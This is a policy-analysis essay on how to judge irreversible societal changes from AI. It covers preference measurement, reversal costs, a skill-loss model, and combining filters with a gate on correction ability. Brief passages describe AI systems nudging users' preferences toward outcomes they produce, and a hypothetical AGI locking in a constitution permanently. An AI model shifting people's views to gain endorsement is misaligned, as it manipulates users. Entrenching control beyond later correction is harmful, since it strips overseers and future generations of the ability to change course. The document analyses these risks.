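People's present opinions are the easiest to find out, but they may rest on ignorance. Reflection could correct some errors, though people may not want to act on its conclusions. Forethought compares this to buying your partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after endless ethical reflection, you would spend the money on strangers. Future people will know how things turned out, but they can't vote today, and the change itself affects who they are and what they want.

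A case from Forethought's essay shows how much it can matter when opinions are measured. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Mormons lost a future they valued if we judge by their opinions in 1880, but they lost little if we judge by the opinions most of them hold today. However, the pressure that closed off this future also helped produce today's disapproval of polygamy.

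AI could have a similar effect on future B. Suppose AI systems take over so much work that full-time jobs will never return for most adults. Meanwhile, people ask AI systems for advice about their lives, and the systems tend to describe full-time work as drudgery. Support for B falls from 70% to 50%. With a 60% threshold, the loss of B counts by the old opinions but not by the new ones, because the spread of AI that eliminated B also reduced support for it.

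This is the main objection to the filter, and it applies even if nobody intends the result. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes earlier research which found that recommender systems gain an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Robert Wiblin, summarising his interview with MacAskill, notes that AI systems already talk to millions of people a day about politics, ethical dilemmas and their own wellbeing, and that a handful of people at AI companies effectively set these systems' dispositions. This argument concerns potential influence and doesn't measure how many minds the systems have changed.

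### Fixing the date

The simplest reply is to judge every change by the opinions people held before it began. B's loss then counts, whatever the AI systems later persuade people to think. But this also preserves opinions that people had good reason to abandon. Under this rule, voters in a slave state in 1850 could have protected slaveholding forever. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that widespread use of AI systems with a fixed set of values could similarly tie people to values that are becoming obsolete and slow society's moral development.

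When change is gradual, it is also hard to decide which earlier point to measure support from. Suppose support for B falls from 70% to 66%, then 62%, then 58%, and the last full-time jobs disappear the following year. Just before that final step, support is no longer broad, so the loss doesn't count. Using the original 70% solves this only if someone recorded it before the influence began.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead judges a course of events by whether a person would still support it given their preferences at a chosen final date. This standard allows for people learning, but it also rewards a system for changing their minds, and it wouldn't count B's loss. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on the date and mentions the alternative of requiring endorsement over a period of time.

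A society could also count a loss if the future met the threshold either before or after the change. B would qualify because it had 70% support before the change. But slaveholding in 1850 might qualify too, and a company could gain protection for a future it favoured by persuading enough people to want it. This rule is harder to evade by lowering support for a future, but it protects more futures.

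### Requiring uninfluenced reflection

Another reply is to ask what people would accept after thinking carefully, without pressure from the systems whose effects they are judging. This deals with the objection most directly, because an AI system could no longer win approval for a change by persuading people to accept it. But nobody forms opinions without influence. Parents, teachers and newspapers shape what people think of full-time work, so someone has to decide which influences to set aside. Setting aside an AI system's influence could also mean ignoring accurate information it gave people about the effects of long hours.

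As Forethought points out, people who reflect have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from their starting views. Two careful people who make different choices may end up disagreeing about B. Some people would refuse to reflect at all. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people committed to a religion or ideology may want to guard against reflection, and that future technology might let them screen out other views or modify themselves so that they never consider those views.

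Attempts to formalise the problem haven't found a standard that avoids these drawbacks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models situations in which an AI system can change a person's preferences, and an event's value depends on the person's preferences at the time. It compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

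People can still gather some evidence without knowing what perfect reflection would produce. The experiment on X compared people who saw an algorithmic feed with people who didn't, and researchers could do the same with AI advice. If support for B fell to 50% among people who used the advice but stayed near 70% among similar people who didn't, the advice would probably explain most of the fall. The comparison would become less reliable once nearly everyone used AI systems, because the few who didn't would still talk to people who did. The comparison also couldn't show whether the advice had informed people or manipulated them.

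A reasonable compromise is to start with the earlier opinions and accept a later change of mind only if its defenders can explain what people learned. Someone must then judge the explanation, so counting opinions is no longer enough to apply the filter.

### Futures that only a minority wants

Even if people reflected perfectly, the filter could exclude futures that matter enormously to a few of them. Suppose 3% of a country's people want their children to grow up speaking a minority language. If accepting a future means wanting it for oneself, the loss of the language doesn't count at any threshold above 3%. Lowering the threshold to 3% would protect the language, but it would also protect almost any other future with a small following.

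The result is different if accepting a future means being willing to live in a society where others have what they want. Perhaps 80% of the country would be happy for the language to survive, even though they don't want to learn it. This reading of broad endorsement is more plausible, and it protects many minority ways of life. However, most people would also have been willing to live in a Britain with a broad-gauge railway, so the Gauge Act could fail the test again.

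Tolerance also won't protect minorities whose wishes the majority dislikes. Forethought warns that under majority rule, voters could ban activities they don't especially value but a minority values highly. MacAskill gives the example of a blissful state of mind that some people consider the best thing there is but everyone else makes illegal. A majority vote gives someone who finds the practice slightly distasteful as much weight as someone who has built a life around it.

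Trade could correct this if the law allowed it. A minority that cares a great deal could offer the majority something in return for being left alone, so the strength of its wishes would affect the outcome. But the minority must have something the majority wants. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems have replaced people's labour, so a small community of herders or speakers of an old language would have very little to offer.

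## Can the cost of reversal decide which losses count?

A survey of which futures people would accept doesn't show how hard it would be to recover a lost one. If herders lose their pasture to a plantation, they might be able to buy the land back in ten years, or the plantation might ruin the soil for centuries. The reversal cost filter accounts for this difference by estimating how much money, time, effort and harm it would take to reverse each loss. The more it would take, the more the loss counts against the change.

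In *Reversal Costs*, Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) define a reversal cost as the cost of undoing a decision, and suggest that such costs are in the background of every decision. This is plausible for everyday choices, since most people think harder about getting a tattoo than about buying a shirt. Measuring the cost of reversal also captures differences that a yes-or-no test of practical irreversibility would hide, such as the rising cost of relaying Britain's railways to the broad gauge.

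### Revoking a decision and restoring what it changed

In an afternoon, a minister could withdraw the order that handed disability claims to AI systems, but if the experienced officials had left by then, the claims office would not work as it did before. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, has separate terms for revoking an action and restoring a system. How *revocable* an action is depends on the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. *Reversibility* is the ability to maintain and restore how well a system performs its functions. It ranges from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Claimants mostly need the office to be reversible, because revoking the order is little use to them if nobody can judge their claims.

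Bergen (2017) makes a similar distinction in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*. He calls a technology reversible if people can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its bad outcomes. A country that closes its reactors meets the first condition, but it still has to deal with radioactive waste for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

The cost of reversal also depends on what counts as getting something back. Verbruggen says that whether a substitute will do depends on how much people value a thing's strict identity relative to its function. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, give the example of the Eiffel Tower. Parisians could rebuild it if it fell down, but people who value the original would still have lost it. Pols and Romijn also separate substitutes from compensation, using an example from the philosopher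 Humphrey in which bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water but can't replace the water. By the same reasoning, a pension might compensate a claims official who loses her job, but it wouldn't restore the office's ability to judge claims, so it shouldn't count as part of the reversal cost.

### Distance as a cost

The reachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues designed for simulated robots already includes a simple version of this filter, because a discount factor *γ* below 1 gives slower routes lower scores. If an option was immediately available and people can now be sure of regaining it in *N* years, the loss is 1 − *γ*ᴺ.

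| Years needed to regain the option | Loss if *γ* = 0.95 | Loss if *γ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whoever chooses *γ* has to decide how patient a society should be. The loss also can't exceed 1, so with the lower value of *γ*, an option that takes 200 years to regain looks the same as one that is gone forever. The formula counts only time, so ten years of negotiation would score the same as ten years of civil war. A designer could treat money and harm as extra years, but would then have to decide how many years to add for each life lost.

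### How cheap must reversal be?

In the earlier example, a government gained 10 by handing over disability claims at once, and then faced an equal chance of gaining 20 or losing 24. Waiting to learn the outcome first was worth 10, while handing the claims over at once was worth only 8 because nobody could undo it.

Suppose now that the government can take the function back at a cost of *c* as soon as it learns that the handover has gone badly. If *c* is below 24, it will pay *c* instead of losing 24. Acting now is then worth

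10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × *c* = 20 − *c*/2

| Reversal cost *c* | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 or more | 8 | 10 |

So acting now is better only if reversal costs less than 20. This break-even figure depends on the odds. If the chance of a good outcome is *p*, acting now is better when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than 10, so the early benefit must exceed the average amount the government will spend on reversal. With only a 20% chance of a good outcome, reversal would have to cost less than 12.5. With a 60% chance, the government should act now whatever reversal would cost.

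In *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, Davis and Cairns (2015) study the same range for business projects, from completely irreversible to completely reversible. If a project is completely reversible, an investor should go ahead once its cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the investment, roughly what the money could earn elsewhere. The investor has no reason to wait for more, because they can always take the money back.

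Regulators face the same choice when they can approve an activity beforehand or intervene afterwards. By 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission was suing Facebook over conduct that included its earlier purchase of Instagram. Bocconi University uses the case to introduce research by the economists Ottaviani and Wickelgren on when regulators should rely on prior approval. Ottaviani stresses regulators' uncertainty when they decide, but the cost of undoing a merger also matters. In terms of the example, regulators who let two companies combine their staff and software are betting that *c* will stay low.

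### Why the price rises

That bet often fails because the cost of reversal tends to rise the longer a change has been in place. If *c* starts at 8 and rises by a fifth each year, it reaches 20 after about five years. A government that can't tell before then whether the handover has gone badly would have done better to wait, provided it could have found out in the meantime.

One reason reversal is costly is investment. The ministry sells its old offices and would have to buy new ones to go back. Bergen lists features that Collingridge says make a technology inflexible, including elaborate infrastructure, long lead times, very large units and heavy capital costs. Centralised decisions and concentrated expertise also make reversal harder by helping to create strong coalitions against change.

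Network effects are another reason. Suppose that ten local offices choose a claims system one after another. System A is worth 10 to each office, system B is worth 12, and either is worth 1 more for every other office that already uses it. If the first three offices choose A because B isn't ready yet, the fourth compares 13 with 12 and also chooses A. By the time the tenth office chooses, A is worth 19 and B is still worth 12. Any office that switched alone would lose 7, but if all ten switched together, each would gain 2 because B would then be worth 21.

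Economists call this *path dependence*, because the outcome depends on the order of early events, some of them trivial. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a run of early luck could tip a market towards one technology, even if another would have served people better in the long run. Paul David's best-known example, from 1985, was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

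Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990. They argued that the Navy's study was badly designed and that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, may have been involved in it. A 1956 government study found that typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned the other standard example, VHS's victory over Betamax, because VHS tapes could hold a whole film. They thought path dependence was common, but that it was much harder to find cases where people were stuck with a worse technology even though switching would be worth the cost.

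Retraining every typist would be expensive whichever keyboard is better, so their criticism doesn't show that reversal is cheap. The cost of reversal shows how firmly people are tied to a choice, so it can't settle the dispute over keyboards, which is about whether the choice was a mistake.

Reversal can also cost more than the original change because of *hysteresis*, in which undoing the cause of a change isn't enough to restore the old state. Buhr and colleagues treat it as limited reversibility, and mention research that distinguishes truly irreversible changes from hysteretic ones in grassland that has turned into juniper woodland. Similarly, colleges might close their courses for claims officials once AI systems handle 60% of claims, because too few students enrol. Bringing the share back down to 59% wouldn't reopen the courses. The colleges might wait until it had fallen below 30% and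 they could be sure that their graduates would find jobs.

Political institutions also affect how hard a change is to reverse. Buckley (2012) argues in *Reversing* that parliamentary systems seem better able to undo bad laws than the American system, with its separation of powers, and that bad court decisions may be even harder to reverse because judges follow precedent. The same law could therefore count as a larger loss in the United States than in the United Kingdom.

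Governments can deliberately make their policies harder to reverse. In *Reversal Costs and Executive Overreach*, Antonioli and Trombetta (2026) model a government that introduces a policy of doubtful legality before a court can rule on it. If reversal costs rise steeply enough with the policy's scope, the court strikes down mild policies but lets aggressive ones stand to avoid the disruption. The government anticipates this and goes further than it would otherwise want to. Antonioli and Trombetta find that phasing policies in, reviewing them faster and suspending them until the court rules all reduce the problem.

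The case also shows that a high reversal cost is a reason to refuse a change before it is made, but a reason to leave it alone afterwards. A society that applied the filter only to changes already made would reward whoever had acted fastest.

### A model of lost skills

Lost skills may be the most important source of rising costs in a society that delegates work to AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a mathematical model of the process. *H* is how capable people are at some kind of work and *D* is the share of it that they delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to

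d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, which happens only while people still do some of the work themselves, and is slow if they have almost no skill to build on. The second part is forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more. *α* sets the speed of learning, *β* sets the speed of forgetting, and *ε* is a small amount that lets people with no skill start learning. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI capability, *K*, exceeds people's own, and grows faster when others are already delegating.

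While *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skill left. Their starting point determines which outcome they reach.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people whose behaviour varied partly at random. Average capability at the end stayed above 0.8 while *K* was below 0.8. It was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and below 0.05 at 0.95. It fell most steeply at a *K* of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. The threshold stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the other settings. The paradox in the paper's title is that a better AI system can leave people much less capable. The equations alone don't produce a threshold at 0.85. Random variation in the simulation pushes people towards full dependence earlier than the equations predict.

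If people with no skill left stop using AI altogether, they recover slowly because their learning is proportional to *H* + *ε*, which starts at only 0.01. Park and colleagues say that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a recovery time of about 78 units in one place and about 2,000 units to regain half of full capability in another. Solving the equation with their settings gives about 92, and the model doesn't specify how long a unit would be for a whole society, so their claim has little support.

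Regaining the first tenth of full capability takes about 50 of those 92 units. A society that had kept that tenth, perhaps as a small corps of practising officials, would reach the halfway point in about 42 units. Regular practice also helps before a collapse. With *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly manually more often during quiet parts of a flight.

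The evidence for the model is weak. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate using four studies of people who relied on technology. In one, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others in an exam without it. In another, experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to examine patients' bowels became 21% less likely to find precancerous growths when they worked without it. But each study supplied only one observation to set one number, so the model was bound to fit.

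A larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted well with three adjustable numbers, while other models that fitted slightly better needed 16 or 30. Scores tended to fall more steeply in countries where the internet spread further, but school curricula and many other things also changed in those years, and the pandemic closed schools. Most of the period also came before AI systems could do people's homework.

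Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis and that their evidence concerns only how fast skills fade. They have no data on people who lost nearly all of a skill and then tried to regain it, so the slow recovery is also untested. The model gives a reason to worry that *c* may rise suddenly, but a ministry can't use it to predict when this will happen.

### Who pays, and does anybody try?

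The break-even figure of 20 assumed that the government would reverse a handover that went badly. Suppose it does so only with probability *r*. Acting now then beats waiting only if

*r* > 4/(24 − *c*)

If reversal costs 8, the chance that the government goes through with it must be above one in four. Even if reversal were free, the chance would have to be above one in six. A low cost doesn't show that a lost option will come back, because ministers may not want to admit a mistake and the company that runs the system will probably lobby to keep it. Bergen adopts the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for trying out new technologies responsibly, which include both the possibility of stopping and the willingness to stop. Buhr and colleagues add that whether researchers describe an environmental change as reversible may affect how much people are willing to spend on dealing with it.

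A single price for reversal also doesn't show who would have to pay it. Pols and Romijn define a change as irreversible *for* a particular party (one person, all of humanity, or anything in between). Roughly, its effects must last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party must be unable to get the means to undo them, and it must have lost something it has reason to consider irreplaceable (or gained something, such as nuclear waste, that has no equivalent). Their main example is Tanzania, where the government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country can expect the land back, but only after the farmers who lived on it have died. Similarly, a minority can't repeal a law against it, even though the government can.

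If reversal cost means the least anyone would have to spend, the farmers' loss looks modest, because the government could buy out the lease. But the cost is prohibitive when measured against what the farmers themselves have. This second reading is fairer when the people who gained from a change won't pay to undo it. Pols and Romijn point out that such losses also leave a community less able to recover from later ones, so the cost of reversing each loss depends on what the community has already lost.

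### Good changes and losses without a price

The filter works less well for changes that people welcome. Electrification would be ruinously expensive to undo, and the filter counts that expense against it. In *Irreversibilities in climate action*, Wilson (2025) lists renewable energy and electric cars among his examples of irreversibility, which he connects with path dependence, tipping points and returns to scale. When electric cars become as cheap to buy as petrol ones, as they have in Norway, drivers have less reason to go back. People who want to slow climate change hope for this. Pols and Romijn note that education can also be an irreversible improvement.

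A defender could subtract the benefits of a change from its reversal cost. The losses from electrification would then no longer count, but this requires judging whether life with electricity is better than life without it. A defender could also say that nobody wants to reverse a good change, so nobody will ever bear the cost of reversing it. This is often true, but if rulers had designed a population to support them, that population wouldn't want to reverse anything either.

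Other losses, such as the death of an unrecorded language, have no price because nothing would restore them. If such a loss counts as infinitely expensive to reverse, so must the loss of the working hours that Jones gave up to play tennis, and the filter becomes the same as the plain irreversibility test. If substitutes count, those hours become cheap to replace, but the language may too, if someone decides that the national language is a good enough substitute. People have to decide what they valued about a thing before they can say what it would cost to replace.

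Verbruggen reaches a related conclusion about cost-benefit analysis. He considers it useful for simpler decisions but unreliable for very complex ones, where people face trade-offs they can't express in money. For example, a ministry can estimate the cost of rehiring fifty officials, but it would find it much harder to price the return of a political culture in which citizens expect officials to explain their decisions.

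Reversal cost is most useful for comparing two ways of doing the same thing. Suppose one plan hands every disability claim to AI at once, and another provides the same service but keeps a fifth of the claims with human officials. If going back would cost 30 under the first plan and 8 under the second, people who disagree about AI in government still have a reason to prefer the second, as long as the extra staff don't cost too much. The figures would also help them decide how long a trial should last and which skills to keep in practice. But reversal cost doesn't help people choose between recording a dying language and preserving the last broad-gauge locomotive, because both would be impossible to replace.

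## What do the four filters say about the same cases, and can they be combined?

Like reversal cost, the other three filters each handle some cases badly. Combining several filters might work better, but people first need to know where they disagree. The verdicts below are this report's own judgements, and someone who set the standards differently could reach different verdicts on several cases.

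### Five cases

1. A country abolishes slavery in its constitution, as the United States did with the Thirteenth Amendment.
2. A country adopts electric power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class electricity as a general purpose technology, meaning one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses and many effects on other fields.
3. A minority language dies out as AI translation spreads. Suppose hospitals stop hiring staff who speak it, newcomers stop learning it, and parents see less reason to pass it on. (Translation could also help a language survive, by letting its speakers use it everywhere.)
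4. A ministry hands disability claims to AI systems until no official can decide one. Sahoo describes how this could happen. Managers come to see human judgement as a slow and expensive step, they bypass it, and the experts leave for other work. His account is a speculative model set around 2049, not evidence from real welfare offices.
5. In a purely hypothetical case, AI systems enforce a popular constitution for ever.

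| Case | Plain test | Value relevance | Correction ability | Broadly endorsed states | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Electrification | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Death of a minority language | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Welfare decisions handed to AI | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Borderline |
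| Constitution enforced by AI (hypothetical) | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Passes | Fails |

All five changes permanently close some option, so all five fail the plain test.

Abolition passes three of the filters because nobody should have the option of owning slaves, freed people gain a say in correcting their government's mistakes, and few people today would accept a slave society. It fails the fourth, reversal cost. Restoring slavery in the United States would require another constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and would do immense harm to the people enslaved. Because the filter includes that harm in the reversal cost, abolition does worse on it the more harmful restoring slavery would be, which is plainly the wrong result.

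Electrification gets the same verdicts as abolition. A few people would prefer to live without electricity, but a household can still do so, and people can still close a harmful power station. Removing electricity from the whole country would kill many people. The four filters therefore don't distinguish a change that ended a great wrong from one that merely replaced an inconvenient way of living. Reversal cost mainly measures how much people's lives have come to depend on a change.

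The language's death fails on value relevance because its speakers, and some outsiders, have reason to value the language. It also fails on reversal cost if nobody recorded the language. It passes under broadly endorsed states only because, in the table, accepting a future means wanting it for oneself. If it were enough to be content for others to speak the language, its death would probably fail there too. The country can still correct its mistakes in general, so how well a society governs itself is a separate matter from how much it has lost.

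In the disability claims case, by contrast, claimants want prompt and accurate decisions, and most don't much mind who makes them. If the AI systems decide well, the option of a human decision has only modest value. But once no official can judge a claim, nobody can tell whether the systems are still deciding well. People can therefore lose an option they don't especially value and later find that they needed it to protect something they do value.

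### A constitution enforced for ever

The fifth case comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's essay on lock-in. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. To make the idea vivid, MacAskill assumes that a single country, company or alliance has become so dominant that no outsider can interfere. This power could then take four steps:

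1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country, or all military and police robots might obey the constitution and watch for attempts to build disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places so that no accident can destroy them all.
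4. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. In the past, founders died and later generations reinterpreted or ignored what they had written, but a stored AGI would not die. MacAskill adds that a single country could do the same within its borders, and the arrangement could last indefinitely if that country kept a stable share of world power.

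All of this depends on getting the first step right. Großmann cites a proof that no finite set of observations can generally certify that a system meets an alignment standard across an unlimited range of situations. Reloading the original wouldn't solve this, because it would show how later versions had drifted but not what was wrong with the original. A country might end up permanently enforcing something slightly different from the constitution its people approved.

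Suppose, however, that the training works, 90% of adults support the constitution, and it allows every other future that most people would now accept. (Without that last condition, it could fail the endorsement filter by ruling out a rival constitution that people liked just as much.) The change then passes the endorsement filter but fails on correction ability, because those adults' grandchildren can't alter the constitution no matter what they learn. Its reversal cost is extremely high by design. Whether it fails on value relevance depends on what the constitution forbids and whether anyone will later have reason to want those things.

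The 90% have reached a rare and valuable agreement, but it reflects their views at one moment and gives no protection if those views are mistaken.

A less rigid version might avoid the problem. If the constitution contained a workable amendment procedure and the AI systems enforced it as faithfully as the rest, they would protect later generations' ability to change course. The arrangement could also expire. MacAskill thinks countries might want AI systems to enforce some treaties between them, to avoid the waste of economic conflict and war, but not necessarily for ever.

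### Three rules for combining the filters

To combine the filters, people have to say how large each loss is. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss).

| Case | Value | Correction | Endorsed futures | Cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare decisions handed to AI | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Death of a minority language | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

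The simplest rule is a *weighted sum*:

total = *w*₁ · value + *w*₂ · correction + *w*₃ · endorsed futures + *w*₄ · cost

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the cases tie at 0.45. If value gets 0.4 and the other filters 0.2 each, the language scores 0.50 and delegation 0.40. If correction gets 0.4 instead, delegation scores 0.52 and the language 0.38. The scores are the same throughout, so anyone who may choose the weights can choose which change looks worse.

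The sum also lets a low score on one filter offset a high score on another. A change that completely destroyed a society's ability to correct its mistakes but did no other immediate damage would score 0.25 with equal weights, well below the death of the language. A society that refused only changes above 0.4 would allow it.

Under an *any-one-fails* rule, a change fails if its score on any filter is too high. With a limit of 0.5, delegation fails on correction, and the language fails on value and cost. This rule keeps a low score on one filter from offsetting a high score on another, but all five cases in the earlier table fail it. Abolition and electrification fail on reversal cost alone, so the rule has much of the same problem as the plain test. Requiring a change to fail every filter would be too lenient, because all five cases would pass, including the permanent constitution.

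A *gate* tests the loss of correction ability separately. If that loss is above 0.5, the change fails, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, people weigh the remaining losses against one another and against the benefits. Delegation scores 0.8, so it fails. The loss of the language scores 0.1 and passes, though the country may still decide to save the language after weighing the other losses and the benefits. Abolition and electrification also pass, and their benefits easily outweigh the difficulty of reversing them.

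A good reason to use correction as the gate, rather than, say, value, is that people will sometimes choose the wrong weights. If they give minority languages too little weight this year, they may lose one language for good, but they can give the next one more weight. If they lose the ability to correct mistakes, they will have to live with the wrong weights as well as the losses.

However, a change with a correction loss of 0.51 fails the gate even if it would save thousands of lives, while one with a loss of 0.49 can pass even if it offers only a modest convenience.

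### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists have argued about a similar rule since 1952, when Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a *safe minimum standard* for renewable resources such as animal species and groundwater. *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) returns to his original version. Many resources have a critical zone, and if stocks fall below it, people can no longer reverse the decline at an acceptable cost. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted society to stay out of the zone as cheaply as it could. Nobody knows exactly where the zone begins, so he advised erring on the safe side.

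He also thought that specifying how people should use a resource was more practical than fixing the quantity they must leave. This would help with the gate, because an auditor would struggle to establish that a ministry's correction loss was 0.5. The auditor could much more easily check whether officials still decide a fifth of the claims themselves and whether anyone investigates when the officials and the AI system reach different decisions.

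The best-known version of the standard allows exceptions. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, holds that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. He regards how large is too large as a question of fairness between generations. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, therefore call the standard a "soft constraint". They quote Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, who observe that routine analysis counts giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef as a gain. Under the standard, people don't make such trades routinely, and they can let a species go extinct only after a serious and searching inquiry.

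Bryan Norton and Michael Toman suggest a similar division for environmental policy. Markets and ordinary regulation would handle choices whose effects are modest or short-lived, and the public would debate those whose effects could be large and irreversible. This is close to a gate followed by weighing, except that a choice stopped at their gate goes to a more demanding debate instead of failing automatically. A softened gate for correction ability could work the same way, sending any change that scored above 0.5 to a special inquiry.

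Most environmental economists have not adopted the standard. Some doubt that the losses are large enough to justify it. Bishop and Scott cite David Simpson and Amy Craft's estimate that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research, even on assumptions that favour conservation. Others think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can deal with irreversibility by including quasi-option value. Bishop and Scott reply that the analysis needs probabilities, and people making decisions about extinction often can't list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each is. The same is surely true of people deciding whether to hand public functions to AI systems.

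Supporters of the standard once hoped that game theory would justify it without probabilities, through the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found that whether the rule supports the standard depends on which game is used to model the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam is worth 10 but will wipe out a plant, and that a disease costs society 100 if there is no cure.

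- In an insurance game, the plant is known to contain a cure, but nobody knows whether the disease will strike. Without the plant, the worst outcome is a loss of 100. With it, society loses at most the 10 from the dam, so the rule favours the plant.
- In a lottery game, the disease is already here, but nobody knows whether the plant contains a cure. If it doesn't, a society that saved the plant loses 110, and one that built the dam loses only 100. The rule now favours extinction.

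Seidl and Tisdell discuss a reply by the economist Palmini, who prefers to minimise *regret*, the gap between what one gets and the best one could have got. In both games above, saving the plant leads to a regret of at most 10, while destroying it can lead to a regret of 90, so this rule favours saving the plant both times. But Seidl and Tisdell conclude that choosing between this rule and the other depends on values. The case for a gate on correction ability likewise depends on how cautious people think they should be, which they can't derive from a theorem.

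### Who sets the threshold?

American law on endangered species began as a strict gate and then acquired exceptions. According to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 originally did not let federal agencies go ahead with a project that threatened a listed species. In 1978, the Supreme Court read the Act as requiring agencies to halt extinction "whatever the cost". It stopped work on the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was more than 80% complete, because the dam would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish.

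Less than five months later, Congress created a committee of senior officials, known as the God Squad, with the power to grant exemptions. Salon's *Trump’s "God Squad" pits energy vs. endangered species* (2026) recounts that the committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress then allowed it anyway. The committee exempted another dam, in Wyoming, on condition that the developers protect whooping crane habitat downstream.

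In March 2026 the committee exempted all oil and gas activity under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico. *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (Nilsen 2026) reports that environmentalists fear for Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and of which about 50 are left. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that lawsuits on behalf of endangered species made it harder for companies to plan new drilling and so harmed national security. Several committee members pointed out that the Act obliges them to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. In such cases, the defense secretary in effect decides alone what burden is too great.

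Environmental groups challenged the exemption. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that a district court dismissed their cases because only the federal appeals courts may review the committee's decisions. The groups had withdrawn their petitions from the appeals court, so the remaining case is one that oil and gas interests brought over whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption. The court scheduled argument for January 2027.

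Exceptions to a gate on correction ability would be more dangerous. Conservationists can still oppose the next exemption if the whale dies out, but if a government exempts itself from keeping honest statistics or independent courts, people will find it harder to oppose whatever it does next. The officials who ask for such an exemption are often the ones who would gain from it, so it would be unwise to let them score the loss or decide alone. A ministry that wanted to automate its claims, for example, could find a consultant to produce the score it needed.

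Seidl and Tisdell take up the economist Ulrich Hampicke's question of for whom a cost is unacceptable. He thinks conservation seems unaffordable in many poor countries only because wealth is so unequally distributed. Similarly, a minister who says a country can't afford human claims officials may mean that better-off taxpayers would rather not pay for them.

Seidl and Tisdell also recommend requiring whoever wants to exploit a resource to show that doing so is safe. Critics object that nobody can prove this absolutely. Seidl and Tisdell answer that who must provide the proof is a separate question from how strong it must be. A ministry could have to show that its staff found most of the errors that auditors had planted in a sample of claims, without having to prove that they would catch every error.

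### Many small losses

Even an honest ministry could pass every check and still lose its ability to correct mistakes. Suppose that each reform removes a tenth of whatever ability remains. Every reform scores 0.1 on its own, far below the limit of 0.5. After *n* reforms, the total loss is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.47 after six reforms and 0.52 after seven. The ministry has then lost more than the gate would allow in a single step, but no single step has come near the limit.

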